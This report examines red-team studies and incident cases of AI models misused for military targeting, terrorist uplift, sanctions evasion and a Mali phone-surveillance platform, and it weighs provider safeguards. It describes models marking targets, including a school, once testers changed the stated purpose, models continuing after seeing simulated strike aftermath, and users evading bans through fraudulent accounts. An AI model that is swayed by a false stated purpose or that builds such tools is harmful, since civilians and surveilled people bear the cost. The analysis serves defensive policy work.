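The testers built a 3D scene of an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, villagers, journalists and ambulances, and asked the models to mark military targets in drone pictures. In a second exercise, a model reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. Each time it reported people, a simulated strike followed, and the model then received a picture of the result. The third exercise used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, before the American strike on the school there.

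*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so once the testers changed the stated purpose of the task. But results differed widely between models. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) gives rates for the drone pictures, and EconoTimes gives them for Minab.

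| Exercise and model | Purpose as first stated | Purpose changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone pictures, at least one target marked: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Drone pictures, at least one target marked: GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Minab, school marked as a target: Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Minab, school marked as a target: GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| Minab, school marked as a target: GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
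| Minab, school marked as a target: GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

GPT-6 Astra was at first among the models that marked targets least often, but it marked them more often than Sonnet 5.5 after the testers changed what they said the pictures were for. Its low first score therefore depended almost entirely on the stated purpose, and a dishonest user can lie about that. The OpenAI models never marked the school at Minab under the first purpose, but this is poor evidence that they recognised it as a school, since they marked it in roughly a third of trials when the purpose changed.

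In the Minab trials, Opus 5.5 marked the school about as often whatever the user said. The difference between 69 and 72 percent is a single trial, because each percentage comes from 32 trials.

Most models also continued after seeing casualties. In the second exercise, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations and received a picture of the aftermath for 20 of them.

In its test, Vals AI did not ask any model to decide on a strike, which it says models typically refuse to do. It also says that general-purpose models are still too slow for live targeting and too large for a drone's onboard computer. The more practical danger is that someone could use a model to label thousands of hours of battlefield video, then train a small, fast detector on the labels. This is realistic because the Russian drone team had already trained a detector on Ukrainian combat footage.

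It is debatable whether a model should refuse these requests at all. An officer authorised to use the model would want it to mark targets correctly, so in that case Opus 5.5's marking of the school is an accuracy problem. When the customer is anonymous, it matters whether the model refuses. Anthropic said that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on updates to its models' training that cover drones.

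#### A third of what?

For *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist cases, to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave "usable uplift" (32 percent, according to DW). Headlines in July 2026 applied this figure to chatbots instead of responses, reporting that about a third of chatbots might help terrorists. DW made the same mistake at the top of its article.

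*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that 15 of 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. The researchers judged uplift by running equivalent web searches to see what a competent person could find in a similar time, then grading how much more the model had supplied.

Models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent of responses, the model began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a program that identified refusals by their opening words would badly overstate safety.

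As in the Vals AI test, the stated purpose mattered a great deal. Models complied with 17 percent of requests that announced a harmful purpose and 42 percent of technically identical requests that gave a harmless one. They also refused around 80 percent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

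The average of 32 percent is a poor guide to any one product. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and third parties had deliberately removed the safety training from two of these. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The average for the other 25 would be about 27 percent, assuming that each model received the same number of prompts and that every compliant answer from the two altered models counted as uplift. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

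Hadley calls the results a lower bound because the testers asked each question once, in English, and never followed up, whereas a real user could keep asking. But users of hosted models have accounts, and platforms can do more than refuse to answer. The study measured whether models answer and did not test whether a company would notice one customer sending about 90 questions on planning attacks.

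### Classifiers

Because a safeguard classifier is separate from the model, a company can update it without retraining the model and can make it very strict on one subject. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked every request in an attempt to write a grant application for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The blocked requests led investigators to a platform that was giving researchers covert access to Claude.

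In another biology case, a researcher studying bird flu in mammals could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones, which could have helped much more. Anthropic estimates that the help the researcher got was mainly clerical.

Anthropic has only recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. Code that keeps a delivery drone steady in gusting wind also works for a drone that drops grenades. If the customer doesn't mention grenades, a classifier that reads only the code may not be able to distinguish the two uses. It would then block both customers or help both, depending on how strict it is.

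In its November report, Vals AI said that no classifier had blocked any of its requests. This means that a company can have strong classifiers for one military use and none that work for another. It doesn't mean that the new weapons classifiers had failed, because marking people in a photograph is a different task from designing an explosive.

### Location and identity checks

Companies can also refuse customers from certain countries. The usual check compares the customer's internet address and payment details with a list of supported regions. It stops people who don't try to hide, and it gives the company grounds to close an account even when the work looks harmless. It did not stop the users in Anthropic's weapons cases, several of whom connected through services that hid their location.

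Weak identity checks let one customer pose as thousands. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot AI passed its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If a company requires little more than an email address to open an account, a customer whose accounts have all been closed can open more the next day.

Requiring a passport from every user would make this harder, but it would also create a record linking real names to private questions, including those of dissidents whose governments would like to read it. Companies could instead require strong proof of identity only for their most capable models or for certain kinds of work. That would affect far fewer people, though a state-backed team could probably still find someone willing to let it use their identity.

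### Looking at whole accounts

A user in Russia, GTG-27006, used Claude to help buy equipment. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. One job was to get German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, from a distributor in China. Others involved oxygen systems for aircrew, encryption products, several thousand solar wafers of the kind made for spacecraft, and the construction of a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard.

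Anthropic calls the user's requests to Claude "individually mundane". Claude drafted requests for price quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, wrote tender documents, looked up suppliers, and compiled prices with links for roughly 40 items per tender. Purchasing clerks do the same work every day. The user said that one item, a magnetometer, was for a hospital laboratory, where such instruments can be used.

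The account looked very different as a whole. The emails described the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation but asked for delivery to Russia. In briefings for a director, the user wrote openly that the purchases were a way around European trade controls, and for some orders cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers. No single price request contained all of this, so there would have been no good reason for a classifier that checked them one at a time to block any of them.

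The case also shows how much investigators depend on what a user chooses to type. If the manager had written the briefings without Claude, Anthropic would have had only price requests and a suspicious delivery address. Even with the briefings, it could not confirm that every customer belonged to Russia's government or defence industry.

This kind of investigation takes an analyst time, so the company needs a way to decide which accounts to open.

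#### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, and armed actors control 1,000 of them. Its detection system flags 95 percent of those 1,000 accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, and a real system would likely be less accurate.

| | Armed actors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Accounts the system flags | 950 | about 100,000 |
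| Accounts it misses or leaves alone | 50 | about 99,899,000 |

The system raises about 101,000 flags, of which 950, or about one in 106, are correct. The system is accurate on each account, but there are so many innocent customers that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real cases.

If the company closed every flagged account automatically, it would lock out about 100,000 innocent people to remove 950 armed actors. Using the flags only to decide which accounts to review would work much better. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing them all would take about 25,000 hours, or roughly 13 people working for a year, which a large AI company can afford.

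Suppose the reviewers recognise 90 percent of the armed actors and wrongly suspect 1 percent of the innocent customers. They would flag 855 armed actors and about 1,000 innocent customers, so almost half of their suspicions would be right. Checking those accounts again, perhaps with information from outside the platform, could remove most of the remaining mistakes. But repeated checks help only if their errors differ. If the software flags a civilian drone engineer because the code looks military, the reviewer may do so for the same reason.

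The example counts each account once, but a classifier checks every request. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests, a customer who sends 1,000 of them has about a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the mistakes are independent. Counting flags would therefore make heavy users look suspicious just because they send more requests. Looking for patterns across an account is better, and it could also help investigators catch someone like the procurement manager, who might never trigger a flag.

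The 95 percent detection rate is the least realistic of the invented figures, because armed actors try to avoid being caught. If the system detected only 20 percent of them, it would flag 200 armed actors and the same 100,000 innocent customers. The company would review almost as many customers to find far fewer armed actors, and it could not tell from its own records how many it had missed.

### Bans and warnings

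A ban cuts off the user's access to the model and often to their saved conversations and settings. It is most useful early, before the user has a finished product. Anthropic banned the Russian drone team within four months of the project's start, before any known flight. If the ban had come a year later, the team might no longer have needed help with its software.

Bans do not always keep people out. In May, Anthropic banned everyone it could link to the covert biology platform, but the operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform again through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through business partners whose contracts ruled out storing the customers' text, so Anthropic could not simply search for their conversations.

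The ban still forced the operator to spend time rebuilding, and Anthropic learned more about the network from the second attempt. But each ban is more likely to delay a well-funded organisation than to keep it out permanently. After banning the Russian procurement manager, Anthropic added monitoring to catch attempts to open new accounts.

#### Telling others

OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. Anthropic used the tip to find and remove an account that was producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. Sharing tips this way could also help catch a weapons team that moves from ChatGPT to Claude, but only if both companies take part, and it would not help if the team moved to a model running on its own machine.

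Unlike companies, governments can arrest a buyer, sanction a supplier or stop a shipment at a port. In the procurement case, such measures might matter more than the ban, because a clerk can write price requests without Claude but can't easily replace a distributor that has lost its export licence. Anthropic does not report that any government took such measures.

Companies also have to decide how sure they must be before they report someone. DW reports that British Columbia will sue OpenAI for not reporting violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting there in February 2026. Such cases push companies to report sooner. But if the company in the invented example sent all its flags to the police, it would report about 100,000 innocent people along with the 950 real cases, and the police would have to tell them apart. A specific plan with a place and a date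 is a good reason to call the police at once, but an automated flag alone usually isn't.

### Where monitoring ends

#### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot published the files of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, so banning users from its own service has been of limited use since then. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but other people can remove that training from open-weight models. They had already done so with the two models that complied with nearly every request in the July study. Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published a test of how well its safeguards resist removal.

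The largest models are hard for armed groups to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and needs far more computing power than a person has at home. Most groups would have to rent that power from a hosting company, which could check its customers and notice if it was running a model stripped of its safeguards. Hadley wants hosting companies to make these checks. They would not affect a state with its own data centres, or a group content with a smaller model on a laptop.

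Hadley does not want to ban open-weight models, which let hospitals, companies and small countries keep their data on their own machines. He thinks it would be better to build refusal into a model so deeply that removing it ruins the model, but says nobody has convincingly shown how. Until someone does, a strict closed model mainly protects against people who want more capability than open models offer. Anthropic tested the open models and found them "close enough behind that the gap should not be mistaken for safety".

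#### Classified networks

Claude keeps its training when it runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, but Anthropic can't see how officers use it there, so the company can't investigate accounts or trace a bad answer.

OpenAI says that its cloud-only arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon keeps to the agreed limits. The classifiers it runs there could help with some of those limits, since a request to write software for mass surveillance of Americans might be fairly easy to recognise. But a request to rank twelve buildings looks much the same whether an officer will spend an hour on each or approve all twelve in a minute, and the danger depends on what the officer does after the model has answered.

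A defence ministry is better placed than an AI company to monitor how its officers use a model in targeting. Its own software could flag an officer who approves targets faster than anyone could read the files, without the company needing to see the target list. But the ministry would be monitoring itself, and outsiders would learn of a problem only if the ministry chose to tell them or a legislature forced it to.

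#### Products that outlive the account

A consultant, probably working independently in Mali's capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service. Anthropic tracks the case as GTG-50027. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. It can also infer secret meetings and send an alert when someone on a watch list enters an area.

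One component writes an intelligence file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records in the file, but the component does not require one by default.

Anthropic describes Claude as the main engineering workforce for this work. The finished platform, however, runs on the service's own premises and uses language models installed there instead of Claude. Anthropic banned the consultant, which disrupted the design work, but the platform continued.

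Monitoring can stop software that a user can save, such as the Yemeni weapons team's offline toolkit, only while the user is still building it. The user may send hundreds of ordinary programming questions before the purpose becomes clear. A mobile network, for example, might have legitimate uses for a database of phone records, a map and a voice-matching tool.

#### Would it help to remove the data?

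Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that no approach reliably keeps commercial models from contributing to military surveillance and targeting. They proposed that policymakers consider removing personal data from training material and separating military AI from commercial models. The cases since then support their doubts about safeguards. Removing personal data would protect people whose details a model might otherwise recall from training, but it would have done little in Mali, where the intelligence service already had the phone records. It also would not stop someone from pasting a thousand social media posts into a request and asking who wrote them.

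Separating military from commercial models would at least clarify who is responsible for testing each one, but it would not affect people who use commercial models without permission.

### What the safeguards cost

To investigate whole accounts, a provider has to store what customers write and sometimes have people read it. A lawyer discussing a client's defence, or a reporter working through an interview with a source inside an army, has good reason to want a zero-data-retention contract. The covert biology platform used the same kind of contract to hide its content. Any rule that protects the reporter's conversations from inspection also protects those of an engineer with the same contract.

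Companies can reduce the loss of privacy that monitoring causes, but they cannot eliminate it. They can store text for a short time, let staff read it only after it has been flagged, and record who read what. An automated check that does not keep the text protects privacy better, but like a classifier that reads one request at a time, it cannot detect a pattern across requests, so it would probably have let most of the Russian procurement manager's emails through.

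Refusals also affect people with legitimate reasons to ask. A journalist investigating the Minab strike might give a model an old satellite image and ask which buildings look military, which is almost exactly what Vals AI asked. An aid worker in northeast Nigeria might need to know whether an object beside a road is a homemade bomb, and a researcher interviewing former Boko Haram members might ask whether a story about a weapon is plausible. A model that refused all of these requests would do better in both tests but be less useful to the people trying to document or limit the harm.

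Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark can't measure how often models fail legitimate users, because every prompt in it was harmful. A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score. The rise from 17 to 42 percent when the stated purpose changed is a serious weakness if the user is lying, but models ought to answer some questions for genuine researchers that they would refuse to answer for a self-declared attacker. A better test would include real questions from newsrooms, aid groups and bomb-disposal teams, and would report how often the model failed to help them.

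Anthropic has accepted limits on a good deal of legitimate work in biology, where its recent models restrict access to a wide range of research questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Similar restrictions for conventional weapons would affect many more people, because far more customers write software for drones, cameras and navigation than ask about making a virus spread between mammals.

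One compromise is for AI companies to set looser rules for organisations that prove who they are, much as governments already get their own terms. A large newspaper or the Red Cross could manage the paperwork more easily than a freelance reporter in Bamako, who might also be in the most danger from a record of who is asking about the state's surveillance system. Verified accounts would also be worth stealing, so the companies would have to monitor them too.
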